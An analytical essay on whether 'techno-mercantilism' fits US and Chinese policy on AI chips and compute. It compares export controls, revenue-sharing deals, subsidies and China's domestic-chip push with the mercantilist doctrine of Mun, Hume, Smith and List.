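# Techno-Mercantilism as a Description of National AI and Compute Policy

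## What is mercantilism, and what do people mean by its "techno" and "digital" versions?

Mercantilism was the doctrine and practice, dominant in Europe from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century, of managing trade so that the state gained wealth and power relative to its rivals. In the past decade, scholars, think tanks and commentators have revived the word, usually with a prefix such as "techno-", "digital" or "neo-". They apply it to how governments, above all those of the United States and China, treat advanced chips, leading digital technology firms, and the computing power ("compute") that trains and runs AI models. They disagree about what the word means and which governments it describes. Much of the disagreement arises because the old doctrine had several parts and different writers have adopted different ones.

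### How the doctrine worked

Thomas Mun, a London merchant and from 1615 a director of the East India Company, probably wrote *England's Treasure By Foreign Trade* in 1630; his son published it in 1664. Mun's rule was "to sell more to strangers yearly than wee consume of theirs in value". In his example, England exports cloth, lead, tin and fish worth £2.2 million and imports goods worth £2.0 million. He reasoned that the remaining £200,000 must come home as gold and silver, because foreigners have sent no goods to cover it. A kingdom that keeps this up grows richer, just as a man does when he spends less than his income.

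Most of Mun's advice concerned how to widen the surplus. England should grow its own hemp, flax and tobacco, and carry its exports in English ships so that Englishmen also earned the freight and insurance. It should also import raw materials and sell them on as manufactures. He reported that the number of workers in London winding and twisting foreign silk had grown from 300 to 14,000 in 35 years. England should charge high prices for goods that foreigners needed and could get nowhere else, but undercut rivals who could supply the same goods. He reckoned that cutting the price of cloth by 25 percent could raise the quantity sold by more than half, which would increase total takings by at least an eighth. He noted with satisfaction that cheap English cloth had taken sales in Turkey from the Venetians.

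Mun argued against hoarding coin. Older laws forbade merchants to take gold and silver abroad, but he argued that silver spent on Asian goods brought back more silver than had left when England resold those goods in Europe. England legalised the export of bullion and foreign coin in 1663, though many writers kept demanding the old bans, as Viner records in *Studies in the Theory of International Trade*.

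The Asian trade ran through a chartered company, which had the sole right to trade with the region. Governments sold such privileges and then took part of the profits, as James David Spellman recounts in the South China Morning Post's *US-China chip war*. Mun, a director of the company, used pepper to illustrate the gain. A pound of it sold for 24 pence in London and cost 20 pence from the Dutch in Amsterdam, but at most three pence in the East Indies. The merchant also paid freight, insurance and customs, but that money stayed within the kingdom, so the kingdom as a whole was out only three pence.

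Other laws kept equipment and skill at home. Smith described the British ones in Book IV of *The Wealth of Nations* (1776). Anyone who exported a frame for knitting stockings lost the frame and paid £40. A later act covered every tool of the cotton, linen, woollen and silk trades, and fined the exporter £200 and a ship's master who knowingly took the tools aboard another £200. By the middle of the eighteenth century, the penalty for enticing a skilled worker to practise his trade abroad was £500 per worker and a year in prison, and both doubled for a second offence. A worker already abroad who ignored an official warning for six months forfeited his lands, his right to inherit and the king's protection. Smith wrote that British manufacturers hoped to grow "by the depression of those of all our neighbours".

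Historians long held that all this served power, with wealth valued mainly as the means. The economist Jacob Viner attacked that reading in *Power versus Plenty as Objectives of Foreign Policy* (1948). Practically every mercantilist, he argued in a passage that appears in the Erasmus Forum's *Free Trade Truths* (2023), would have accepted four propositions:

1. Wealth is an essential means to power.
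2. Power is a valuable means to wealth.
3. Each is a proper end of policy in itself.
4. The two agree in the long run, although a state may have to give up some wealth for a time for the sake of its military security.

Viner's evidence is a sample of quotations and episodes, as he admitted, but some of the episodes are hard to reconcile with the older view. In the 1740s, while Britain and France were at war, English insurers covered French ships against capture by the British navy. Parliament debated the practice at length and refused to outlaw it. Magnusson (2015), in *The Political Economy of Mercantilism*, agrees with Viner that mercantilism was a system of both power and wealth, and that almost everyone at the time thought the two went together.

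Mercantilists also measured a country's success against that of other countries. Viner wrote that they took an older belief, that one man's gain is another man's loss, and applied it to nations, so that what mattered was a country's stock of money relative to its neighbours'. DBx (2018) quoted those lines on the blog Cafe Hayek to criticise Donald Trump's trade advisers.

### What Hume and Smith said against it

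In *Of the Balance of Trade* (1752), the philosopher David Hume argued that a trade surplus undoes itself. If four-fifths of the money in Great Britain vanished overnight, he reasoned, wages and prices would fall in proportion. Foreigners would buy the cheaper British goods, and their payments would soon restore the lost money. If the money instead multiplied fivefold, prices would rise until nobody abroad could afford British goods. Cheap imports would come in despite any laws against them, and the extra money would leave to pay for them. A surplus that brings in gold starts a smaller version of this second process, so the country cannot keep the gold.

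Hume accepted that barriers could keep a country's or region's money above the level it would otherwise reach. Great distance and the monopolies of the India companies, for example, kept extra silver in Europe. A government could also lock treasure in a vault, where it would not affect prices, and even a state as small as Geneva might eventually collect nine-tenths of Europe's money this way. He expected a weak state with such a hoard to be conquered for it and a strong one to squander it.

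Hume's objection to accumulating money that circulates is very hard to answer, but it has much less force against accumulating skill and machinery. Hume more or less said so himself. In his account, money settles in proportion to each nation's "art and industry", and those are what a country should look after.

Smith, in *The Wealth of Nations*, added that wealth consists of what money buys. A country without gold mines can buy gold as a country without vineyards buys wine, and no government needs to watch over the supply of either. His charge about the merchants' motive has lasted better. He wrote that merchants brought the doctrine to parliaments and princes who knew that foreign trade enriched the country but not how. The merchants knew exactly how it enriched themselves, but knowing how it enriched the country "was no part of their business". They got the laws they wanted, which raised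 prices for consumers.

Smith's best case was the ban on exporting wool. The cloth makers won it by insisting that nobody could make fine cloth without English wool, and that England could therefore monopolise the world's cloth trade by withholding it. Smith replied that fine cloth was made entirely of Spanish wool and that mixing in English wool spoiled it, so foreign weavers could manage without English wool. The ban did keep the price of wool low inside England, which hurt the sheep farmers and benefited the cloth makers.

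A self-interested lobby can still be right about the national interest. Smith made at least one exception, on political grounds, for the Navigation Act of Charles II, which reserved much of England's trade for English ships. The historian D. C. Coleman points this out in an essay that the Erasmus Forum reprints. He also cautions that the idea of mercantilism came from an opponent, since Smith assembled his "mercantile system" from a century's unrelated measures in order to attack it. German and English historians later enlarged it into a theory of state-building.

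### From bullion to productive power

Later writers kept the aim but changed what a country should accumulate. Helleiner's *The Neomercantilists* traces this line of thought across the world from the late eighteenth century to the early twentieth. In a passage quoted by Phenomenal World (2022), he defines it as the belief, held in the face of Smith's critique, that a state needs "strategic trade protectionism" and other economic intervention to grow rich and strong. Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, asked Congress in 1791 for duties and subsidies to build up American manufacturing. Friedrich List, a German economist, drew on Hamilton and others for *The National System of Political Economy* (1841). As the Rhodes Center Podcast's *The global roots of neomercantilism* recounts, List put industrialisation at the centre and spoke of a country's "productive powers", which included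 far more than its stock of goods. Hume's objection does not apply to this version, since a trained workforce does not flow abroad when prices rise at home, but Smith's complaint about lobbying still does. Some people now use the label approvingly, as The American Conservative does when it tells readers who want the United States to reindustrialise that they are neomercantilists.

### Three modern meanings

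The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, uses the word "mercantilism" to criticise foreign governments. ITIF's *A 10-Point Plan to Grow Your Economy Through Innovation Mercantilism* (2016) is satire, written as a letter of advice to the commerce minister of a developing country. ITIF's *Testimony to the US House Ways and Means Trade Subcommittee* makes the complaint seriously, using the term "digital mercantilism". The term covers rules that keep data inside a country, taxes on digital services, and cloud and technical standards that, in ITIF's view, exist to take money from large American companies or to favour local ones. ITIF counted 67 barriers to moving data abroad in 35 countries in 2017, and 144 in 62 countries four years later. It accuses allies as well as China. For instance, ITIF saw the European cloud project GAIA-X as an attempt to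 displace Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which together held 69 percent of the EU cloud market in 2021. ITIF's *Defending American Tech in Global Markets* (2025) calls many of the same measures "non-tariff attacks", but ITIF (2026) still applied the older word to China in July.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, applies nearly the same phrase to the opposite party, the US government, in his Brookings commentary *Donald Trump's digital mercantilism* (2025). In August 2025 Trump threatened "substantial additional Tariffs" on countries whose digital rules hit American technology companies. Wheeler compares this to the way early modern states shielded their favoured firms abroad. But he argues that instead of protecting companies from competition, as the old policy did, the new one protects a business model that leaves users and society to deal with lost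 privacy, addictive design and misinformation.

The two usages conflict over the EU's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules of conduct for the largest online platforms. ITIF treats the act as part of Europe's push for "digital sovereignty" and asked Congress for a trade investigation of it. Wheeler regards the act as an ordinary exercise of sovereignty, like safety standards for imported cars, and considers the American threats against it mercantilist. They disagree about whether the European rules are fair, and calling either side mercantilist doesn't resolve that.

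*Regulation of platform market access by the United States and China* (Mueller and Farhat, 2021) attributes "neo-mercantilism in digital services" to both countries. Milton Mueller, who studies the political economy of the internet, explained the choice of word in a post for the Internet Governance Project. He observed that American analysts like to call China mercantilist, and that the loudest of them tend to want tariffs, subsidies and security barriers for the United States. He concluded that mercantilism is a pattern of interaction between states, which one bad actor cannot produce alone. His main example is Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment. Washington failed to persuade most of the world to shun Huawei's products, then cut the company off from the American chip technology it depended on. China shut out foreign cloud and information services. Mueller thought the United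 States was possibly the more aggressive of the two. In the Hinrich Foundation's *Asia and digital neo-mercantilism* (2022), he extended the pattern to India, which had banned dozens of Chinese apps and was planning national champions in digital payments.

ITIF's own remedies give Mueller's jibe some support, because they include new trade liberalisation but also limits on sending Americans' data to countries that restrict the outflow of their own. But Mueller takes the defining trait of mercantilism to be the fusion of the economy with the state's political and military interests, and that test alone is too broad, since any arms industry or war economy would meet it.

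### A working definition

There is no agreement on who coined "techno-mercantilism" or what it means. A similar term, "technological mercantilism", appeared as a chapter title in TXF's *The future of global trade* (2015), an article for the trade-finance industry, but seems not to have caught on. Related terms also overlap with it. TechTarget's *Techno-nationalism explained*, for example, treats techno-nationalism and neo-mercantilism as synonyms.

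The Hinrich Foundation's *Techno-nationalism and its impact on geopolitics and trade* (2023) defines techno-nationalism as tying a country's technological capability and self-sufficiency to its security, prosperity and stability. A government can want all of that without caring whether a rival falls behind. Weaponised interdependence is the tactic of coercing another country by exploiting its dependence on one's own suppliers or networks, as in the Huawei case. *State Platform Capitalism* (2026) uses its title term for a form of US-China competition over the whole technology stack, including digital currencies and technical standards.

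Techno-mercantilism, if the word is to keep its connection with Mun and List, is state policy that builds up advanced technological capacity at home, withholds it from rivals or makes them pay for it, and judges success by relative position. A policy fits when it meets all four of these conditions:

1. The government judges gains relative to rivals. A promise to stay ahead of a named country counts, and a promise of cheaper or better services for citizens does not.
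2. It accumulates capacity at home. Chip factories, data centres and engineers take the place of Mun's treasure. The tariff threats that Wheeler describes protect profits and build nothing, so on their own they fall short here.
3. State and firm act together, each supplying something the other lacks, as when a chartered company received a monopoly and the crown received revenue. Regulating a firm, or being lobbied by one, is too little.
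4. The government manages trade to those ends, by taxing, licensing, forbidding or forcing particular sales. A country that pays for research and leaves its firms free to sell the results to anyone has an industrial policy and no more.

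## Do American and Chinese AI policies fit the description?

Hardly any American or Chinese policy meets all four conditions of techno-mercantilism, but each country's policies, taken together, meet most of them. The assessments below are based on each policy's contents and its makers' stated purpose.

| Policy | Judges gains against a rival | Builds capacity at home | State and firm each supply something | Manages trade |
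|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, 2022–2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| US 15 percent revenue share, 2025 | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| US licences and 25 percent tariff on H200 chips, 2026 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| CHIPS Act, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| US stake in Intel, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| American AI Exports Program, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Chinese chip funds and pressure to buy domestic chips | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
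| Chinese rare-earth controls | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### Withholding chips

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to all of China. Earlier controls had mostly targeted military buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes export controls, gave a military reason for the change. BIS tightened the rules a year later, and the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg summarised their purpose as limiting China's ability to buy or make chips critical for military advantage.

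The White House had a wider aim, which Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out in a speech a month before the first controls. He argued that the United States should seek as large a technological lead over China as possible. In *A tool is not a strategy*, the political scientist Sarah Bauerle Danzman (2025) treats that speech as the clearest statement of the administration's policy. Most free traders would also keep weapons parts from a rival's army, but seeking the largest possible lead in a technology that banks and hospitals use is a mercantilist goal, because it is defined relative to a rival.

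Under the controls, a Chinese company that could not import an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country. BIS moved to close this gap in November 2026 with an interim final rule (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

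"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it has a total processing performance of about 15,800, and the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

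The same rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion to China. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can, much as English ships had the advantage in England's trade.

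The controls build nothing at home and impose costs on the chipmaker, Nvidia, which lobbied against them. Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese AI developers, wants them tightened, as Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* recounts. Anthropic's position resembles that of the cloth makers under the wool ban Smith described, and Nvidia's resembles that of the sheep farmers. But Anthropic gives a different reason for its position, arguing that the United States can risk slowing its own development of dangerous systems only if China slows too.

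### Charging for access

The second Trump administration began to sell exceptions to its export controls. In April 2025 it had blocked sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier controls. In August it let Nvidia and AMD resume sales there in return for 15 percent of the revenue. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) reports that Trump had first asked for 20 percent. No regulation set out the terms. Nvidia told investors that officials had voiced an "expectation" of the money, Fortune (2025) reported, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was already presenting the deal as a model for other companies. Nvidia also warned that such a payment could expose it to lawsuits (Capital Brief, 2025).

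Of the policies here, this one most resembles the sale of a royal charter. The firm gave the state revenue in exchange for permission that only the state could grant. But the money went to the Treasury, with no requirement that it be spent on chip factories.

The arrangement for the more powerful H200 is more complicated. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, told lawmakers that Trump first asked for 50 percent of sales, Huang offered 15, and they settled on 25 (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). The government put the deal into law in two parts in January 2026.

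One part was a licensing rule. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials stopped presuming that they would refuse H200-class exports to China and began judging each application on its merits. The exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American users receive
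- no American order will be delayed as a result
- chip factories will not divert capacity from similar or better chips for American users
- an independent laboratory in the United States will test the shipment before export.

BIS wrote that the conditions should ensure that China's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". The 50 percent cap makes this relative goal explicit by writing a ratio between the two countries into the regulations.

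The other part was a 25 percent tariff on imports of the same class of chip. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) justifies it as necessary to restore domestic chip production. That justification is weak. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that the tariff falls on chips not intended for use in the United States. The tariff therefore gives American chipmakers almost no protection in their home market.

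The tariff collects the government's cut. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the licensing rule favours only exports from the United States, so chips bound for China must first enter the United States, where the tariff applies. The government may have chosen this route because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. England's Navigation Acts similarly required merchants to ship colonial sugar and tobacco through English ports before selling them on the Continent.

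Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Treasury Secretary Bessent said the same week that he saw no need for further restrictions on Nvidia's older chips, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

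### Subsidy and ownership

The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 was meant to build chipmaking capacity in the United States, which controls and fees do not do. Congress provided about $52.7 billion, including $39 billion to help companies build and equip chip factories, and added a 25 percent tax credit for such investment. Companies that took the money could not materially expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. The Commerce Department also required recipients of more than $150 million to return part of any profits well above their forecasts.

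The ten-year restriction distinguishes the act from ordinary industrial policy, because the government pays for factories at home on condition that firms don't build them in a named rival country. The restriction limits where firms build but not whom they sell to, so the act manages trade only in combination with the export controls that followed two months later.

In August 2025 the Trump administration bought 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, under an agreement that Intel announced. The money came from $5.7 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion from a programme for secure military chips. The government also dropped the profit-sharing terms on Intel's earlier grants. It took no board seat, but it received an option to buy another 5 percent at $20 a share if Intel gave up majority ownership of its chip-manufacturing business. That option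 makes it more expensive for Intel to sell its factories, so the stake does protect domestic capacity. But the terms aren't aimed at a rival and don't manage trade, so "state capitalism" describes them better than "techno-mercantilism".

### Selling the AI stack abroad

In July 2025, Trump signed an order to promote exports of the whole AI stack. It created the American AI Exports Program, under which groups of companies propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications, and the government supports selected packages with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. The stated aims were to extend American leadership and to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, presented the order as one of three that put the administration's AI Action Plan into effect, and spoke of "AI diplomacy" (remarks reproduced in Backer,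 2025).

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, calls this strategy mercantilist. Replying to readers of his essay, he describes an administration that wants to export on its own terms in a "unilateral relationship". American firms would sell and Europeans would pay, without gaining a say over the technology or a share of the revenue through fines. He also compares a full AI installation abroad to a fortified trading post. Such a post gave a chartered company a permanent position in a foreign market, and a data centre full of American chips running American models could do the same for American firms.

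Leicht thinks the administration is divided. He attributes its attacks on European regulation largely to officials with different grievances, and thinks the attacks hurt the export strategy. In *Making American AI Export Promotion Work*, he argues that export promotion could give countries frontier AI they would otherwise lack, while establishing the American stack before China can produce enough chips to compete. He therefore does not regard the strategy as pure exploitation. IMD, a Swiss business school, is harsher, describing the programme as a bid to make the world dependent on American code. Phenomenal World (2025) compares it to J. A. Hobson's account of imperialism, in which financiers and industrialists push the state to find foreign outlets for their surplus capital.

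The programme fits the second condition least well, because the data centres it finances are abroad. Some of the bilateral deals made alongside it do require investment in return, though. Bauerle Danzman reports that Saudi Arabia obtained chips as part of a $600 billion investment package, and that South Korea, which had preferential access under Biden, now faces conditions that include investing in American data centres.

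Promotion and denial conflict because promotion seeks sales to create dependence, while denial forgoes them to keep a lead. The choice between them depends partly on how AI develops. If AI systems soon build their own successors, a lead of months might prove decisive, and Rhodium Group finds that many supporters of tight controls reason this way. If progress stays gradual, customers' habits and suppliers' revenues matter more, and cutting China off mainly gives Chinese chipmakers a captive market. Huang made a similar argument.

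A government could combine the two by selling to everyone except China, and GovAI's *Export Controls and Export Promotion* presents promotion abroad as a way to protect the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claimed both aims in November 2026, when *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) committed the country to "promoting the global adoption of American technology" while announcing a rule that makes American chips harder to buy in five countries. That July, BIS (2026) had loosened controls for the United Arab Emirates.

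Buyers also notice when their supply depends on changeable US policy. Lawfare reported that the Commerce Department banned exports of Anthropic's Fable 5 model and then reversed itself, and that a Japanese laboratory advertised its own model as free of "the risk of export controls".

US policy on selling chips to China has ended up close to Mun's advice to charge the most where the buyer has no other supplier. The administration withholds the best chips, charges for the H200, and allows sales of weaker chips on easier terms. But Mun assumed that the buyer wanted to keep buying, which may not be true of China.

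### China's measures

The Chinese government has spent a decade trying to end China's dependence on American chips. Its National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, buys shares in Chinese chip companies with money from the finance ministry, state banks and other state-owned firms. It raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $47 billion) in 2024.

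The government also steers customers towards the companies it funds. In 2025 it urged Chinese firms not to use the H20, and in November of that year Reuters reported that officials had told state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. After Washington approved H200 sales to ten Chinese companies, Beijing withheld permission for large-scale imports. In November 2026 about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong, while several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reports carried by AsiaOne. This policy matches Mun's advice to grow one's own hemp and flax, even though the foreign product is better and Chinese companies are short of computing power.

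Whether China's pursuit of its own chips counts as mercantilist depends on the first condition. A country that fears being cut off can want its own chips without caring how its rival fares, and American controls have given China good reason for that fear. But the State Council's 2017 AI plan set the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, which means ranking first, even though the plan names no rival.

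The rare-earth controls are easier to classify. China dominates the refining of these metals, which go into magnets and chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced that foreign companies would need a licence to export many goods in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value. It would review applications individually when the goods were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses. BIS has long claimed similar authority over foreign goods made with American technology.

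Within weeks China agreed to suspend the measures. In exchange, the United States suspended for one year, to 9 November 2026, a rule that extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by those already on it, according to Squire Patton Boggs. Each government used a restriction on the other to bargain with, which supports Mueller's view that mercantilism requires more than one state.

### Is compute the new bullion?

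Compute resembles Mun's treasure in that governments can count it and compare their stock with a rival's, but the two differ in most other respects.

Unlike gold, chips lose value as better ones arrive. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, estimated in 2024 that AI chip performance per dollar rises by about 30 percent a year. At that rate, matching the performance of $100 billion worth of new chips would cost about $27 billion five years later (100 / 1.3⁵).

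Suppose a rival starts with nothing and spends $20 billion at the end of each year. At the starting prices, its purchases would be worth $26 billion, $33.8 billion and $43.9 billion, a total of $103.7 billion, so it catches up in three years for $60 billion. If both had been collecting gold at a steady price, catching up would have taken five years and cost $100 billion.

The example is simplified, since a shortage can keep old chips expensive and a country that is ahead will normally keep buying. But it shows that a country must keep spending to maintain a lead in compute. The H200s in Hong Kong are the closest parallel here to a locked treasury, and at Epoch's rate, the cost of replacing them would fall by 23 percent after a year in storage.

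Chips also produce things. Mun valued silver as trading capital, but silver could only buy goods, while a data centre can be used to write software or train the next model. Hume's objection therefore does not apply to compute, because extra computing power yields extra output and not merely higher prices. Compute is closer to List's productive powers, although the ability to make chips is the longer-lasting power. The United States has a great deal of compute but much less ability to make chips, and the White House concedes that domestic chip production falls short of domestic demand.

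Finally, unlike bullion in a vault, which benefits the state that guards it, a data centre can be used from anywhere by whoever rents it. This is why BIS had to write the November 2026 rule.

### Other readings of the American policies

Bauerle Danzman warns against classifying governments by the policy tools they use. The last three American administrations all used export controls, blacklists and foreign investment screening, but she argues that they had different aims. The first Trump administration exploited other countries' dependence on the United States, and presented its harshest measures, such as the one against Huawei, as exceptions within an open trading system. The Biden administration sought technological supremacy through detailed rules and consultation with allies, an approach she calls "securitized embedded liberalism".

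She borrows from the political scientist Robert Gilpin and proposes "expansionary mercantilism" as a description of the second Trump administration's policy. Her main evidence is a 2025 memorandum on foreign investment, which addresses only what investment does for American power, treats investors as instruments of their home governments, and omits the usual commitments to reciprocity and non-discrimination.

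Biden and Trump do differ, as she says, but mostly in procedure and in how they treated allies. Biden sought the largest possible lead while subsidising factories and withholding chips, and those aims are at least as mercantilist as what came after. Careful rule-making doesn't make them less so, since the British laws Smith described also specified their penalties to the pound.

By June 2026 Bauerle Danzman doubted that even mercantilism described the administration's conduct. She drew on Alexander Cooley and Daniel Nexon, who argue that the purpose of Trump's foreign deals is to enrich insiders. Her example is a deal, brokered by Trump's envoy Steve Witkoff, that lifted chip restrictions on an Emirati technology firm chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan. Around the same time, an investment firm that Tahnoon also chairs bought $2 billion of a digital currency from a company whose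 co-founders include Trump, Witkoff and their sons.

Private profit was part of mercantilism too, and Smith thought it explained most of the system. But merchants still had to argue that their privileges strengthened the kingdom. If officials sell access for their own benefit, "corruption" is the better word. The November 2026 rule, which came after her essay, complicates her case because the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it, and it gives up revenue to protect a lead.

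In *Trump's AI Policy Is Indefensible*, the journalist Derek Thompson calls the AI Action Plan "the furthest thing from a mercantilist document". The administration raised tariffs to their highest level since the 1930s but exempted about $34 billion a month of imported computers and parts that AI companies need. It also scrapped Biden's plan to ration chips worldwide and reopened sales to China, which infuriated committed protectionists. Thompson attributes this to officials running separate domains under a president who likes deals and watches the stock market, rather than to a unified theory.

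The tariff exemptions are weaker evidence than Thompson supposes, because mercantilism was never only about high tariffs. Mun wanted raw silk to come in freely so that Londoners could work it and sell it abroad, and duty-free servers for American data centres follow the same logic. Thompson's point about the missing theory is stronger. Anyone who sees a single doctrine in Biden's subsidies and Trump's fees may be making the same mistake as Smith, who grouped disparate policies into one "mercantile system".

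The political economist Stephen Weymouth argues that states are reacting to the power of private AI companies. His view fits the events of 2025 and 2026 well. Huang personally bargained the president down from 50 percent to 25, and Nvidia's spending on federal lobbying rose almost sevenfold between 2024 and 2025. The view fits the first chip controls less well, because they came out in October 2022, several weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and well before AI developers had nearly as much influence as they do now.

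## Do these policies deliver what they promise, and at what cost?

American controls have kept Chinese firms far behind in compute, although smugglers may have supplied a third of what those firms have. How long the lead lasts depends heavily on how fast China learns to make its own chips.

In December 2026, Rhodium Group, which sells research on China, projected the compute gap under two American policies. It measured the gap as the ratio of compute installed in the United States to compute available to Chinese firms. Under a "transactional" policy, Washington lets Chinese firms rent American chips through the large American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, Washington cuts off remote access, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

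| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7x (the peak) | 5x | 3x |
| Strict enforcement | 12x | 17x | 5x |

These projections assume that one policy or the other is applied consistently. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent mix of the two is more likely, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation. Rhodium also says either policy would first require closing the smuggling and rental loopholes, which no administration has managed to do so far.

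If American policy has no effect on Chinese chip output, strict enforcement leaves a larger gap in both columns. People who think controls backfire would object that strict enforcement makes Chinese output grow fast. On that view, the fair comparison is between strict enforcement with fast growth and the transactional policy with slow growth. Even then, on these figures, both policies leave the United States with a 5x lead in 2030, and strict enforcement gives it a much bigger lead in 2027. The case against controls then has to rest on what happens after 2030, when a larger Chinese industry would keep growing, or on drawbacks that the ratio leaves out.

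### Have the controls built up Huawei?

The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that the restrictions promoted Chinese self-reliance and a parallel system of innovation outside Western influence. A ban on Nvidia's best chips gives Huawei customers, revenue and programmers willing to write software for its products. Huawei would struggle to find these if Chinese companies could choose freely, because they would mostly buy Nvidia chips.

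The brokerage Bernstein projects that Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market will fall from 39 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2026, with Huawei taking about half the market (Park, *The Great Decoupling*). Beijing's own pressure on companies to buy domestic chips accounts for some of that fall.

Huawei's AI chip output is limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, rather than by a lack of customers. The United States restricted exports of that memory to China in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, put Huawei's output at 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025,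 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, even on the generous assumption that Huawei would make 800,000, two million and four million chips in those years.

Huawei gains little from a captive market it cannot fully supply, so the backfire argument looks weak for the next two years or so. That argument gets stronger towards 2030, when Epoch expects Chinese memory production to narrow the shortage. Huawei's profits from its captive customers could help pay for the added production.

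The existing stock of chips is also concentrated in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

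Despite a sevenfold advantage in compute, the US seems to lead China in AI models by only months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months, and attributes this to both the chip controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Analysts cited by Tao (2026) in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, accept that tighter controls could partly constrain access to advanced computing, but expect demand for cheap AI services to speed the move to domestic chips.

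### How much gets through?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI compute.

Epoch estimated the amount of compute smuggled into China in two ways. First, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, subtracted some for false or failed cases, and scaled up the result to account for undetected smuggling. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volumes they handle. The median estimates were about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, respectively. The first depends heavily on a guess that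 investigators detect about a quarter of the traffic, which Epoch based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, makes up about two-fifths of the alleged total. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between its founding in 2023 and late 2025, but Nvidia's inspections of its sites accounted for only about 86,000. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 or so went. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six affiliates on its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026. In the rule, the department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not state that any had taken place, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out.

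*US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Justice Department has opened a criminal inquiry and that Nvidia says it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, 17 months before the blacklisting. Treasury Secretary Bessent blamed the Commerce Department for the delay, and Rhodium Group recounts reports that Commerce paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export control agency. On 3 December Jensen Huang, by then back as Nvidia's chief executive, told senators he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with the controls (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

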